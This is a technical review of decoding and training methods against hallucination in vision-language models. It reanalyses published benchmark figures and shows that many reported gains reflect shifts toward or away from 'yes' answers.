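Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which dates from 2023, runs the model twice, once on the image and once on a copy with random noise mixed in. Each token then gets a new score:

new logit = (1 + α) · logit with the image − α · logit with the noisy copy

The number α sets the strength and is usually 1. In a yes/no question only two tokens matter. Let m be logit(yes) − logit(no) for the real image and m′ the same difference for the noisy copy. Subtracting the new score of "no" from the new score of "yes" gives

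new margin = (1 + α)m − αm′ = m + α(m − m′)

The model answers "yes" if the margin is above zero. Suppose someone asks whether there is a dog in the birthday photograph, which has none, and the model leans the wrong way with m = 0.5. That is a probability of about 62% for "yes". With α = 1, the result depends on the noisy copy:

- If m′ = 1.2, the new margin is 2 × 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.2. The answer changes to "no", which is correct.
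- If m′ = −0.3, the new margin is 2 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.3. The answer stays wrong, and the probability of "yes" rises to about 79%.

At this strength, VCD corrects a false "yes" only if m′ is more than twice m, so the noise has to make the model much more inclined to report a dog. VCD's designers expected this because a model with little to look at should fall back on its language prior, which favours objects that usually belong in such a scene. But a model could also answer "no" to a very noisy picture because it can't see a dog or anything else. The subtraction would then push its answers towards "yes", whether or not the object is there.

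Two related methods use the same subtraction but degrade the input in other ways. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction to the prompt, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the image patches that seem least relevant. To keep the subtraction from promoting absurd words, all three methods use a plausibility constraint, which removes every token whose original probability is less than a fraction β (often a tenth) of the top token's.

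### Where the gains on POPE come from

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, checked what the noisy copy does to LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used POPE questions on MSCOCO photographs and on photographs from GQA:

| | MSCOCO, random objects | GQA, adversarial objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without VCD | 87.1% | 80.9% |
| Accuracy with VCD | 88.6% | 78.0% |
| "Yes" answers without VCD | 39.2% | 54.0% |
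| "Yes" answers with VCD | 46.4% | 63.3% |
| "Yes" answers to the noisy copy alone | 28.2% | 41.3% |

The noise made the model answer "no" more often, as in the second worked case, so VCD produced more "yes" answers in both sets. Half of the right answers are "yes". The extra "yes" answers helped on the MSCOCO questions, where the model had answered "yes" too rarely, but hurt on the GQA questions, where it already did so too often.

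To test this explanation, the team built two sham remedies that can't detect an invented object. One added a request to answer "yes" if possible. The other switched the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. On the MSCOCO random questions they reached 87.6% and 89.6%, and the second beat VCD.

The plausibility constraint can also raise scores on its own. A model can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or it can sample tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. In one of the team's examples, LLaVA is asked about a mobile phone that isn't there and gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling produces the wrong answer about once in eleven tries. With β at 0.1, the cutoff is 9.1%, so the constraint removes "yes" and sampling can only produce "no". On GQA questions, adding the constraint to plain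 sampling raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points, compared with 1.3 to 2.8 for the whole VCD procedure. The constraint accounts for nearly all of the gain on popular and adversarial objects and a little over half on random ones.

In a July 2026 follow-up, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues measured the size of the correction question by question. They ran the same model on 9,000 POPE questions and examined its "yes" answers, of which 3,453 were correct and 257 were false. A useful correction would lower the margin for "yes" when the object is absent and leave it unchanged when the object is present. VCD raised it by an average of 3.32 for absent objects and 3.60 for present ones, and it pushed 96.5% of the false answers further towards "yes". Ranking the answers by the size of VCD's correction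 separated false from true with an AUROC of 52.3%, barely better than guessing. ICD and SID did somewhat better, at 63.9% and 69.1%, but SID also raised the margin for both groups, and ICD's average shifts were far too small to change a typical answer.

The same counts show how a method can raise accuracy while making the model more prone to invent objects. Half of the 9,000 questions are about objects that are present. LLaVA missed 1,047 of these and invented only 257 objects, so a push towards "yes" has about four times as many misses to correct as there are existing inventions. Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's correction with one constant number for all questions, and the best constant raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%, higher than any of the three contrastive methods. They chose that constant by trying a range on the same questions, so its result is slightly inflated.

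In a captioning test, the team replaced the correction with random noise that had the same average and spread. An invented object appeared in 57.2% of LLaVA's captions with VCD, 51.4% with the noise, and 50.0% with plain greedy decoding. Greedy decoding also beat VCD and SID on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B.

### A test without "yes" and "no"

These results are damning for VCD, but other contrastive methods may deserve more credit. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, avoided the bias towards "yes" by showing models 2,000 MSCOCO photographs and asking them to choose among five objects. In the main version, one object is present and four are absent, including one that often appears together with something in the picture. For each object w, the team computed how much the degraded input changed its score:

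Δ(w) = logit(w | image) − logit(w | degraded input)

The subtraction helps only if Δ is larger for the present object than for the absent ones. In November 2026, the team reported these results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Method | Questions where the correction favours the present object | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
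| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

AvisC changes the image vectors based on the attention they receive. Both AvisC and SID raised accuracy on all four models tested (the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP), while VCD did not raise accuracy on any of them. ICD is less dependable than it appears in the table, because it lowered accuracy on the single-answer questions for both InstructBLIP models, from 47.2% to 41.7% and from 21.8% to 12.8%.

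Some of these gains may have the same cause as those on POPE. If the degraded run gave all five objects equal scores, the subtraction would multiply every gap between them by 1 + α. The ranking would stay the same, but sampling would pick the top object more often. The paper describes its measure as "sampling accuracy", so a method could score well just by making the choice less random. A comparison using greedy decoding would show how much of AvisC's 12-point gain remains without sampling.

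On yes/no questions, AvisC raised the share of present objects that the model recognised from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered the false-positive rate from 8.1% to 7.0%. A real correction should improve both rates, but making the sampling less random would too. VCD raised the false-positive rate to 10.4%.

### Colours and materials

CONCOR covers only objects. The most direct test on attributes is of VISOR, a method for diagnosing and treating attribute errors. To develop it, Zhang, Zhan and Wang (*When Visual Signals Mislead*, 2026) asked three models questions about photographs, such as whether a jacket is leather. The photographs come from VAW, a collection in which people have marked attributes that an object has and some that it lacks. The right answer to 3,597 of the questions is "no", so every "yes" among the three models' 10,791 answers to them is a false positive.

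For each question the team recorded the margin m with the real photograph and the margin m₀ with a plain grey square. They call m the visual signal and m₀ the language prior, and then correlate each with whether the model wrongly said "yes":

| Model | Correlation of m with false "yes" | Correlation of m₀ with false "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.755 | 0.177 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.760 | 0.066 |
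| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.835 | 0.066 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the visual signal predicts these errors and the language prior barely does. The first half of this conclusion is true by definition. The model answers "yes" exactly when m is above zero, so m would predict false positives even if the picture had no influence, and m also includes whatever the prior contributes. The team also points to the absence of false positives among 278 cases in which m₀ favoured "yes" but the model answered "no" to the real photograph. A false positive requires a "yes" answer, so selecting cases that ended in "no" ruled them out.

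The weak correlation for m₀ counts against the idea that these models mostly answer attribute questions from the wording alone. But a grey square contains no jacket, so a "no" may be a sensible answer about the square and reveal little about what the model expects of jackets. For Qwen and InternVL, however, leaving out the image altogether gave similar margins.

The prior seems to matter somewhat for colour. Across 49 colour words, those with a higher average m₀ tended to have more false positives, with a correlation of 0.42. For materials, the correlation was 0.03.

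#### What VCD did

Zhang and colleagues then applied VCD. Their main comparison has false positives rising by about 4 points on colour for all three models and staying exactly the same on material. A second table in the paper lists no change on colour either. The two tables can't both be right, but the accuracy and the share of "yes" answers in the main comparison provide a check. If n is the share of questions whose right answer is "no", then

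false-positive rate = (share of "yes" answers − accuracy + n) / 2n

For every model without VCD, this reproduces the published rates on colour and material. With VCD, it confirms that errors on colour increased, although by a little less than the published figures for InternVL and LLaVA. It also contradicts the unchanged figures for material:

| Model | Colour, without VCD | Colour, with VCD | Material, without VCD | Material, with VCD (published) | Material, with VCD (calculated) |
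| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.8% | 38.0% | 15.7% | 15.7% | 21.0% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 31.6% | 35.6% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 21.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.2% | 51.3% | 25.8% | 25.8% | 28.2% |

So VCD probably made these models accept more false materials as well as more false colours. For states, such as whether something is open, the published rates barely changed for Qwen but rose by 2.4 points for InternVL and 4.5 for LLaVA. The paper reports identical state results for VCD and ICD, which looks like a copying error, so at least one of the two sets is unreliable.

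#### Why colour and material might differ

Zhang and colleagues propose two kinds of failure. For colours and states, the margin points towards "no" on average, but only weakly, and many questions end up on the wrong side of zero. Moving the dividing line should then help. Their calibration rule answers "yes" only if

m − γm₀ > 0

with γ fitted in advance. False positives on colour fell to 22.2% for Qwen, 15.4% for InternVL and 29.8% for LLaVA.

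This rule has the same form as VCD. Dividing VCD's new margin by 1 + α gives m − (α / (1 + α))m′, so the two differ only in the degraded image and in how the weight is chosen. VCD's failure on colour is therefore not evidence against every kind of subtraction. However, the rule mainly made the models answer "no" more often. The published accuracies imply that recognition of true colours fell from about 84% to 72% for Qwen, 84% to 67% for InternVL and 83% to 67% for LLaVA. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 to 3 points.

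For some materials, moving the line between "yes" and "no" doesn't help. With words such as "rubber", "paper" and "leather", the margins for objects not made of the material scatter widely around zero. The margin for the grey square is also zero or below with these words, so subtracting it never weakens a false "yes" and can strengthen it, as in the second worked case. The calibration rule changed nothing on material for Qwen and InternVL. For LLaVA, false positives fell by 7.2 points, but the share of true materials missed rose by 7.1 points.

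The team supports this account with a signal-to-noise ratio for each word, the size of its average margin divided by the standard deviation of its margins. Across 46 material words, the ratio correlates at −0.916 with the false-positive rate. This is not strong evidence for the account, because arithmetic nearly guarantees it. If a word's margins follow a bell curve centred below zero, the ratio determines what share of them is above zero, about 27% for a ratio of 0.6 and 2% for a ratio of 2.

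There is better evidence that the models contain some of the information they fail to use. A classifier trained on Qwen's vectors at layer 28 of 36 lowered false positives on material by 10.8 points, but raised the share of true materials missed by 5.6 points. Some useful information about material seems to reach that layer and then get lost before the answer. If so, some of the errors would be a form of override, though the language prior would not be what overrides the information.

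Labels also affect the measured error rates. "Steel" had the highest false-positive rate of any word the team examined closely, 45.5%, but the object was visibly metallic in 18 of the 20 false positives. If these doubtful cases are not counted as errors, the rate falls to 4.5%. The same check did not change the rates for rubber, paper and leather.

For the words that calibration can't help, VISOR offers two other fixes. The model can decline to answer when a word's ratio is low, which reduced Qwen's false positives on material from 15.7% to 10.2% but left 14.2% of the questions unanswered. It can also load a small set of extra weights trained for one material. Across six words, this lowered the average false-positive rate from 38.1% to 23.9%, but "steel" is one of the six, so part of the improvement is agreement with questionable labels.

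All of these results come from three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters answering yes/no questions about a known list of words. They don't show whether contrastive decoding changes the colours and materials that a model mentions unprompted in a description.

### Uncertain answers about relations

For relations, Zheng and colleagues started from a warning sign. When LLaVA gave a wrong answer about a relation, the average probability of that answer was 67% on Reefknot, 76% on MMRel and 80% on R-Bench. The team gives up to 95% as the usual figure for truthful answers. They measured the uncertainty as entropy,

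E = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

where x runs over the possible answers. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when the answers are equally likely. Wrong answers became clearly more common above an entropy of 0.6. Park and Li's much weaker result for the probabilities of words in captions suggests that this sign works better for short answers than for descriptions.

Detect-then-Calibrate, the remedy that the team built on this finding, leaves confident answers alone. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, set to 0.9, it compares the model's final probabilities with the ones it would give two layers earlier, and picks the answer with the highest value of

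log [ (1 + α) · p_final / (α · p_earlier) ]

With two possible answers and logarithms to base 2, an entropy of 0.9 means that the likelier answer has a probability of about 68%. Intervening only when that probability is lower, which VCD doesn't do, should leave many correct answers unchanged.

In the formula as printed, the factor (1 + α)/α is the same for every answer, so α has no effect on the choice. The formula also favours the answer whose probability grew most in the last two layers, although Zheng and colleagues argue that relation errors appear in those same layers. The program they ran may differ from the formula.

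The researchers compared error rates on LLaVA-13B with those of VCD, DoLa and OPERA. DoLa contrasts the model's final layer with earlier ones, and OPERA penalises a model for relying too heavily on a few words that sum up the text so far.

| Method | Reefknot | MMRel | R-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.1% | 40.4% | 29.5% |
| VCD | 38.3% | 42.0% | 22.1% |
| DoLa | 37.0% | 39.7% | 23.5% |
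| OPERA | 35.7% | 39.2% | 26.7% |
| Detect-then-Calibrate | 34.5% | 21.7% | 22.0% |

VCD made the model worse on Reefknot and MMRel but reduced its errors on R-Bench by 7.5 points, as much as the method designed for relations did. The paper doesn't report how often the model answered "yes", so we can't tell whether VCD shifted the balance of answers here as it did on POPE.

A broader test also gave mixed results. In *Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran VCD on five open models and five sets of questions about relations, mostly actions. VCD raised accuracy in 14 of the 25 combinations and lowered it in 11, with changes from −6.8 to +8.3 points. It raised accuracy for all five models on R-Bench questions about two marked objects. On R-Bench questions about the whole image, it lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy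 from 82.8% to 81.4%, so the large gain in the earlier comparison may depend on which questions are included.

On MMRel's action questions about real photographs, VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 71.1% to 64.7%. If the correct answer is "yes" for half of these questions and "no" for the other half, the published accuracy and F1 imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 56% to 70%. VCD again made the model more likely to say "yes", which it already did far too often.

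#### Detect-then-Calibrate in someone else's hands

In its own paper, Detect-then-Calibrate reduced errors by 2.6 points on Reefknot, 18.7 on MMRel and 7.5 on R-Bench. Gong and colleagues later included it in a comparison on three 7B models. It gained 0.5 to 1.0 points on Reefknot, for both yes/no and multiple-choice questions, and about 3 points on each model on Hal-Eval's relation questions.

The gain on Reefknot may be smaller because the first test used a larger LLaVA, or because the team behind the later test was presenting a rival method and had little reason to look for the best settings for an older one. The later test also left out MMRel, where the improvement had been largest, so it neither supports nor refutes the 18.7-point gain. Until someone repeats the MMRel test, it is safer to expect a gain of 1 to 3 points.

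### More attention to the image

Another family of fixes makes the model attend more strongly to the image patches. Gong and colleagues tested one such method, PAI, on LLaVA-1.5. As they increased the attention, F1 on POPE rose steadily, by a total of 3.11 points. Accuracy on Reefknot rose slightly under mild amplification, then returned to its starting level. Answering "yes" more often can raise F1, so part of the POPE gain may be another shift in the balance of answers. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to assume that a fix for object errors will work on other kinds of error.

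Gong and colleagues suspected that where a model attends matters more for relations than how strongly it attends. To decide whether a man is blowing out candles, for example, a model has to attend to both his face and the flames. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe the relation between two named objects and compared 500 correct descriptions with 500 faulty ones. In the faulty ones, attention tended to stay on the image patches that had received the most attention early on, which they call visual inertia. In a separate sample of about 1,000 descriptions, the model stated the relation correctly in 58.3% of those where attention moved least and 71.2% of those where it moved most.

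This could mean that stuck attention causes errors, or that hard pictures produce both. As a test of cause, the team added the attention from the previous step to the current one:

new attention = normalised (current + λ · previous)

At λ = 1, accuracy on Reefknot's yes/no questions fell from 64.4% to 47.7%. Mixing two steps also changes how concentrated the attention is, so the team ran a control that matched the concentration using only the current step, and accuracy fell to 55.9%. About half of the drop therefore came from the change in concentration and half from keeping the old focus. Forcing inertia on a model hurts its accuracy, but that doesn't prove that the milder inertia of normal operation causes its usual mistakes. Accuracy below 50% on yes/no questions also suggests that the strongest setting breaks something in the model.

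Their remedy, Inertia-aware Visual Excitation (IVE), keeps a running average of the attention each patch has received. If a patch's attention rises well above its average, IVE multiplies the patch's contribution by 1.1. If a patch stays prominent without rising, IVE reduces its contribution by up to 10%, depending on how often this has happened before. For a one-word yes/no answer, that history comes mainly from the model's processing of the question, a setting quite different from the long descriptions in which the team first observed inertia.

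IVE raised accuracy on Reefknot's yes/no questions by 2.7 to 2.8 points on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, while VCD raised it by 0.1 to 0.3 points in the same comparison. IVE was designed to reduce relation errors, and on Hal-Eval with LLaVA-1.5 it gained 5.1 points on relations, compared with 1.9 on objects and 1.7 on attributes. These improvements are small, and even with IVE, LLaVA-1.5 got about a third of Reefknot's yes/no questions wrong.

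### Do fixes for relations help with objects?

Qin and colleagues also built a method around attention, but for actions in particular. Relation-aware visual enhancement (RVE) first looks for the parts of the model that respond to verbs. Attention in a transformer runs through many parallel units called heads. The team asked the same question with two different verbs, such as whether a man holds or rides a surfboard, and measured how much each head's attention to the image changed:

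sensitivity = ‖A − Â‖ / (½(‖A‖ + ‖Â‖))

where A and Â are the head's attention to the patches with the first and the second verb. The most sensitive heads tended to look at the body parts involved, such as a pointing hand. RVE increases attention to the patches that these heads pick out, except for those that the least sensitive heads also pick, which are mostly background.

On MMRel's action questions about real photographs, RVE raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 71.1% to 78.1%. Again assuming equal numbers of true and false statements, the false-positive rate fell from about 56% to 38%, which is what a fix should do and the opposite of VCD's effect. However, these settings were the ones that worked best on these photographs, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. When Gong and colleagues rebuilt RVE from its description and ran it on Reefknot, it gained 0.3 to 1.0 points.

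Qin and colleagues also tested RVE on POPE, but only with LLaVA-1.5-7B. On random and popular objects, RVE was more accurate than VCD and VAF, another method for reducing invented objects, which adjusts attention. On adversarial objects, RVE was 0.07 points behind VAF. IVE also improved results on POPE, by more than it had on Reefknot. Both teams present these results as a sign that their methods also reduce invented objects.

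The published numbers don't bear that out. POPE has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, so accuracy and F1 together determine the share of present objects that a model recognises:

recall = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (1 − F1)

The false-positive rate then follows from recall and accuracy, as it did for R-Bench. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the results before and after each method are:

| POPE setting | RVE: accuracy | RVE: absent objects accepted | IVE: accuracy | IVE: absent objects accepted |
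| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 87.1% → 88.6% | 2.1% → 2.4% | 83.3% → 90.5% | 6.2% → 14.0% |
| Popular | 85.8% → 87.2% | 4.6% → 8.5% | 81.9% → 86.9% | 9.0% → 13.9% |
| Adversarial | 83.0% → 83.7% | 7.9% → 9.5% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 24.1% → 28.7% |

In every setting, the model accepted more absent objects after the change, so the change did not reduce invented objects. Accuracy rose because the model also recognised more of the objects that were present. This improvement is useful, and may be worth the extra false alarms to someone who wants to know what is in a picture.

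The two baselines also differ for what should be the same model. Yin and colleagues measured 87.1%, 85.8% and 83.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding on MSCOCO, close to Qin and colleagues' baseline and well above the one Gong and colleagues used. If all three teams asked the same questions, IVE scores about 3 points higher than greedy decoding on random objects and 1 point higher on popular ones, but 3 points lower on adversarial ones. In captions, where the model chooses what to mention, IVE slightly reduced the share with at least one invented object, from 68.1% to 65.8%.

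## Trials of training fixes: do they carry over to attributes and relations?

Unlike decoding fixes, training fixes change a model's parameters. The most common one for false descriptions is preference tuning, in which developers give an already trained model pairs of answers and adjust it to favour the better answer in each pair. They have mostly judged the results by counting the objects the model invents.

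### How a pair of answers changes the model

For the birthday photograph, a pair might consist of these two sentences:

- Better: "A man sits behind a white cake."
- Worse: "A man sits behind a brown cake."

In an older form of preference tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a second model to score answers and then train the main model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no scoring model. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, give its loss, which for a single pair is

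loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(better) / π_ref(better) ) − log( π(worse) / π_ref(worse) ) ] )

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives to a whole answer, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, often 0.1, controls how far the model may move from the original.

The two models start out identical, so the bracket is zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the white-cake sentence and halves that of the brown-cake sentence, the bracket becomes log 2 + log 2 = 1.39, σ(0.139) is 0.535, and the loss falls to 0.63.

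The log-probability of a sentence is the sum over its tokens, so the words before "white" and "brown" contribute the same amount to both sentences and cancel. This pair so teaches the model about the colour of the cake and very little else. Two long descriptions may differ in many ways, and the model can learn any of those differences. If the better descriptions also tend to mention fewer things, it may learn to mention fewer things.

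### What the pairs in earlier work taught

People often describe preference tuning as training against invented objects. That is accurate for some methods but not for others:

| Method | Source of the preferences | Errors covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-RLHF, RLHF-V | People judged the answers | Whatever people objected to |
| RLAIF-V | An open model scored the parts of each answer | Whatever the model noticed |
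| HA-DPO | GPT-4 corrected the answers, then rewrote both versions in one style | Whatever GPT-4 noticed |
| OPA-DPO | GPT-4V corrected the model's own answers | Whatever GPT-4V noticed |
| CSR | The model rated its own answers, with help from CLIP | Whatever lowered the rating |
| POVID | GPT-4V inserted errors into the worse answers | Objects, attributes and relations |
| CHAIR-DPO | A reward based on CHAIR | Objects only |
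| SENTINEL | Object detectors checked each sentence | Objects only |

According to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), OPA-DPO also scores every sentence from one to four for severity, and the worst errors count for more in training.

Only CHAIR-DPO and SENTINEL deal purely with objects, and POVID deliberately covers all three types. For methods that rely on a model's judgement, the mix of error types depends on which errors that model can detect. Models are especially poor at spotting wrong directions and numbers, so their training pairs probably correct more errors about objects than about positions or counts.

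Xiao and colleagues identify another gap in most of these methods, which correct errors in the answers but use questions that contain no errors. A model trained this way may learn to write more accurate descriptions without learning to reject a false suggestion from the user.

### Low scores on FINER, and the base models behind them

FINER consists of such suggestions, and most of the models that earlier methods had tuned did very badly on it. These are their paired accuracies on the CompreCap photographs, as Xiao and colleagues report them:

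| Model | Objects | Attributes | Relations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-RLHF, 13B | 11.4% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| RLHF-V, 13B | 13.4% | 6.1% | 1.6% |
| OPA-DPO, 13B | 10.9% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| RLAIF-V, 12B | 62.2% | 39.6% | 19.2% |
| Random choice | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

Because FINER gives credit only when a model answers both questions in a pair correctly, the three models that scored below 4% on relations must have strongly favoured one answer, probably "yes".

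These results do not show that the tuning failed, because all four models are built on older base models, and scores on this test depend heavily on the base model. LLaVA-1.6-7B, a newer but smaller model without such tuning, scored 7.6% on relations, and InternVL3.5-8B scored 49.8%. LRV-Instruct, an older method whose training data did include false questions, scored only 5.6%. To judge the tuning, we need scores for the same model before and after it.

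The team did not run RLAIF-V's base, OmniLMM-12B, on FINER, but it compared the two models on other tests. After the training, accuracy on AMBER's relation questions rose from 80.7% to 85.7%. On CRPE, which has questions about parts of a triplet, it rose only from 51.7% to 52.2%. One of AMBER's existence and attribute scores rose by half a point and the other fell from 94.2% to 90.2%, but it isn't clear which one fell because the column labels may be swapped. Accuracy on DASH, which uses deliberately misleading photographs, fell from 79.0% to 76.3%.

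The improvement was larger when the model answered in its own words. On two tests with open questions, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 34% to 29% (MMHal-Bench) and the score rose from 39.9 to 62.4 (HaloQuest). RLAIF-V's training seems to have improved its open answers but changed its closed answers little. Its 19.2% on FINER relations probably comes more from OmniLMM than from the tuning, though confirming that would require a FINER score for OmniLMM.

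### Fewer objects and fewer "yes" answers

Tuned models may give better free-form answers partly because they make fewer claims. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) tested this on four tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Lee made the untuned model stop writing earlier by adding a constant to the score of the end-of-answer token. He raised the constant until the untuned model mentioned only as many of the objects in the photographs as the tuned one did, and then compared their error rates.

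For RLAIF-V, tuning had lowered CHAIRi, the share of mentioned objects that are invented, by 10.99 points. With both models mentioning equally many real objects, RLAIF-V's advantage was 4.25 points. Early stopping thus reproduced (10.99 − 4.25) / 10.99 = 61% of the gain. The last column gives this share for each model on 500 MSCOCO photographs:

| Model | CHAIRi | Real objects mentioned | Kinds of object per caption | Words per caption | Gain reproduced by early stopping |
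| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 90 | – |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93 | 61% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 78 | 77% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75 | 86% |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 84 | Too uncertain |

On a second set of 500 photographs, the shares for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR were 58%, 61% and 74%.

The tuned models write about as much as the original model but about fewer things, so they don't work by stopping early. RLAIF-V's captions are in fact slightly longer than the original's. When Lee pushed RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR to keep writing, at least 94% of the additional object mentions repeated a kind of object already in the caption. Part of the improvement remains in the comparison, most clearly for RLAIF-V, but a plain CHAIR score makes it look much bigger than it is.

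Lee found something similar on POPE. Lee shifted the untuned model's "yes" and "no" scores by a constant until it said "yes" as often as a given tuned model. Its accuracy then matched the tuned model's to within 0.8 points in every setting. RLAIF-V scored 3.4 to 5.6 points below the untuned model before the shift, because RLAIF-V said "yes" too rarely.

Lee studied only objects, but both effects can also change scores for attributes and relations. A model that never mentions the cake can't get its colour wrong, and a model that says "no" more often will reject more false colours without getting any better at seeing colour.

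### SENTINEL: training on objects, testing on everything

Peng and colleagues' SENTINEL method is a good test of whether training fixes carry over to attributes and relations, because its training pairs depend only on whether objects are present. LLaVA-1.5 writes several candidates for the next sentence of a description, and a program lists the objects in each. From "A little black cat sits on a chair", the program keeps the cat and the chair and drops "little" and "black".

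Two object detectors check for every object on the list. A sentence can serve as the worse answer if both detectors fail to find one of its objects, and as the better answer if both find all of them. Objects the detectors disagree on don't count. The process adds the better sentence to the description and moves on to the next one. This produced 8,600 pairs for the 7B model and 7,000 for the 13B model.

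On Object HalBench, a captioning test, the share of the 7B model's descriptions with an invented object fell from 52.7% to 4.3%. The team also asked AMBER's yes/no questions. These are the F1 scores, with HA-DPO for comparison:

| AMBER category | 7B, untuned | 7B, HA-DPO | 7B, SENTINEL | 13B, untuned | 13B, SENTINEL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | 82.4 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
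| Attributes | 64.0 | 66.1 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 72.6 |
| State | 57.7 | 56.5 | 61.3 | 66.0 | 66.6 |
| Number | 69.9 | 78.5 | 74.8 | 74.2 | 81.6 |
| Action | 81.1 | 82.3 | 82.1 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Relations (contact) | 67.7 | 68.7 | 70.6 | 44.9 | 51.5 |

SENTINEL raised all six scores for both models, but the scores overlap because AMBER counts number and action as attributes. The existence score rose most, by 6.3 points for the 7B model and 7.6 for the 13B model. The number score came next, rising 4.9 and 7.4 points, perhaps because overcounting objects is similar to inventing them. The contact score rose 2.9 and 6.6 points, but the action score rose only 1.0 and 0.4.

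AMBER treats "no" as the positive answer, so a general shift towards "no" could produce some of this pattern. The published accuracy and F1 for all questions together allow a rough check, because

correct "no" answers, as a share of all questions = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

For the 7B model, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% and F1 from 74.1 to 79.3. Correct "no" answers therefore rose from about 41% to 46% of all questions, while correct "yes" answers stayed at 30% to 31%, so the gain came from rejecting more false statements. With HA-DPO, correct "no" answers rose about as much, but correct "yes" answers fell by about 2 points.

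SENTINEL's result is the better of the two, but it doesn't prove that the model recognises attributes and contacts more accurately. LLaVA-1.5 answers "yes" too often, and the correct answer to every existence question in AMBER is "no", so a small shift towards "no" would mostly turn wrong answers into right ones. Applying Lee's constant shift to each AMBER category would show how much of the gain such a shift can explain.

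How developers build the pairs may matter too. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) reports that pairs based on visual cues improved scores on CV-Bench, which tests counting, spatial relations and depth. Methods that sample the pairs from a model's own answers left those scores level or lowered them.

### Remedies tried on actions

SENTINEL helped least with actions, and other remedies have also done little for them. *Verb Mirage* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested six existing remedies on LLaVA-1.5, using photographs from HICO that are labelled with what people are doing with objects. The questions keep the object and change only the verb. If someone is holding a cup, the model might be asked whether someone is washing a cup.

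OPERA and VCD change how the model decodes. Nullu edits the model's weights to remove patterns that accompany false answers, and Octopus trains the model to choose among several contrastive decoding methods. REVERIE and HaloQuest are training datasets, and HaloQuest's makers also built the test of the same name. The team's own fix was to train the model on 60,000 examples from Pangea, which merges many datasets of human actions.

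| Remedy | Yes/no: accuracy | Yes/no: F1 | Multiple choice, object named | Multiple choice, object not named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.2% | 57.7 | 57.4% | 51.0% |
| OPERA | 42.5% | 53.7 | 57.3% | 51.1% |
| VCD | 52.4% | 58.0 | 54.3% | 48.9% |
| Nullu | 52.0% | 57.9 | 56.0% | 53.2% |
| Octopus | 52.1% | 57.7 | 46.6% | 47.6% |
| REVERIE | 40.7% | 52.7 | 37.9% | 41.3% |
| HaloQuest | 70.6% | 64.9 | 55.2% | 47.5% |
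| Action examples | 78.5% | 68.1 | 61.7% | 60.8% |

The yes/no results make the two remedies at the bottom of the table look better than they are. The published precision and recall imply that "yes" is the right answer to only about a third of the questions, so a model that always said "no" would get about 66% right. The untuned model did worse than that because it said "yes" to about 71% of the actions that weren't happening. Training on HaloQuest cut this to about 35%, and training on the action examples cut it to about 17%. But the share of real actions that the model recognised also fell, from 97% to about 81% with HaloQuest and 69% with the action examples.

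A model can't improve at multiple choice by saying "no" more often. HaloQuest training lowered both multiple-choice scores, so its gain on yes/no questions probably came mostly from answering "no" more often. The action examples raised both scores, by 4.4 and 9.8 points, which suggests that the model also got better at telling one action from another. Some of the improvement may come from the fact that Pangea's data and HICO's both consist of labelled human actions.

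Wang and colleagues call fine-tuning the most promising approach but describe their own result as "far from satisfactory". On yes/no questions that didn't name the object, such as whether someone is eating something, F1 did not improve (61.8 before fine-tuning, 61.6 after).

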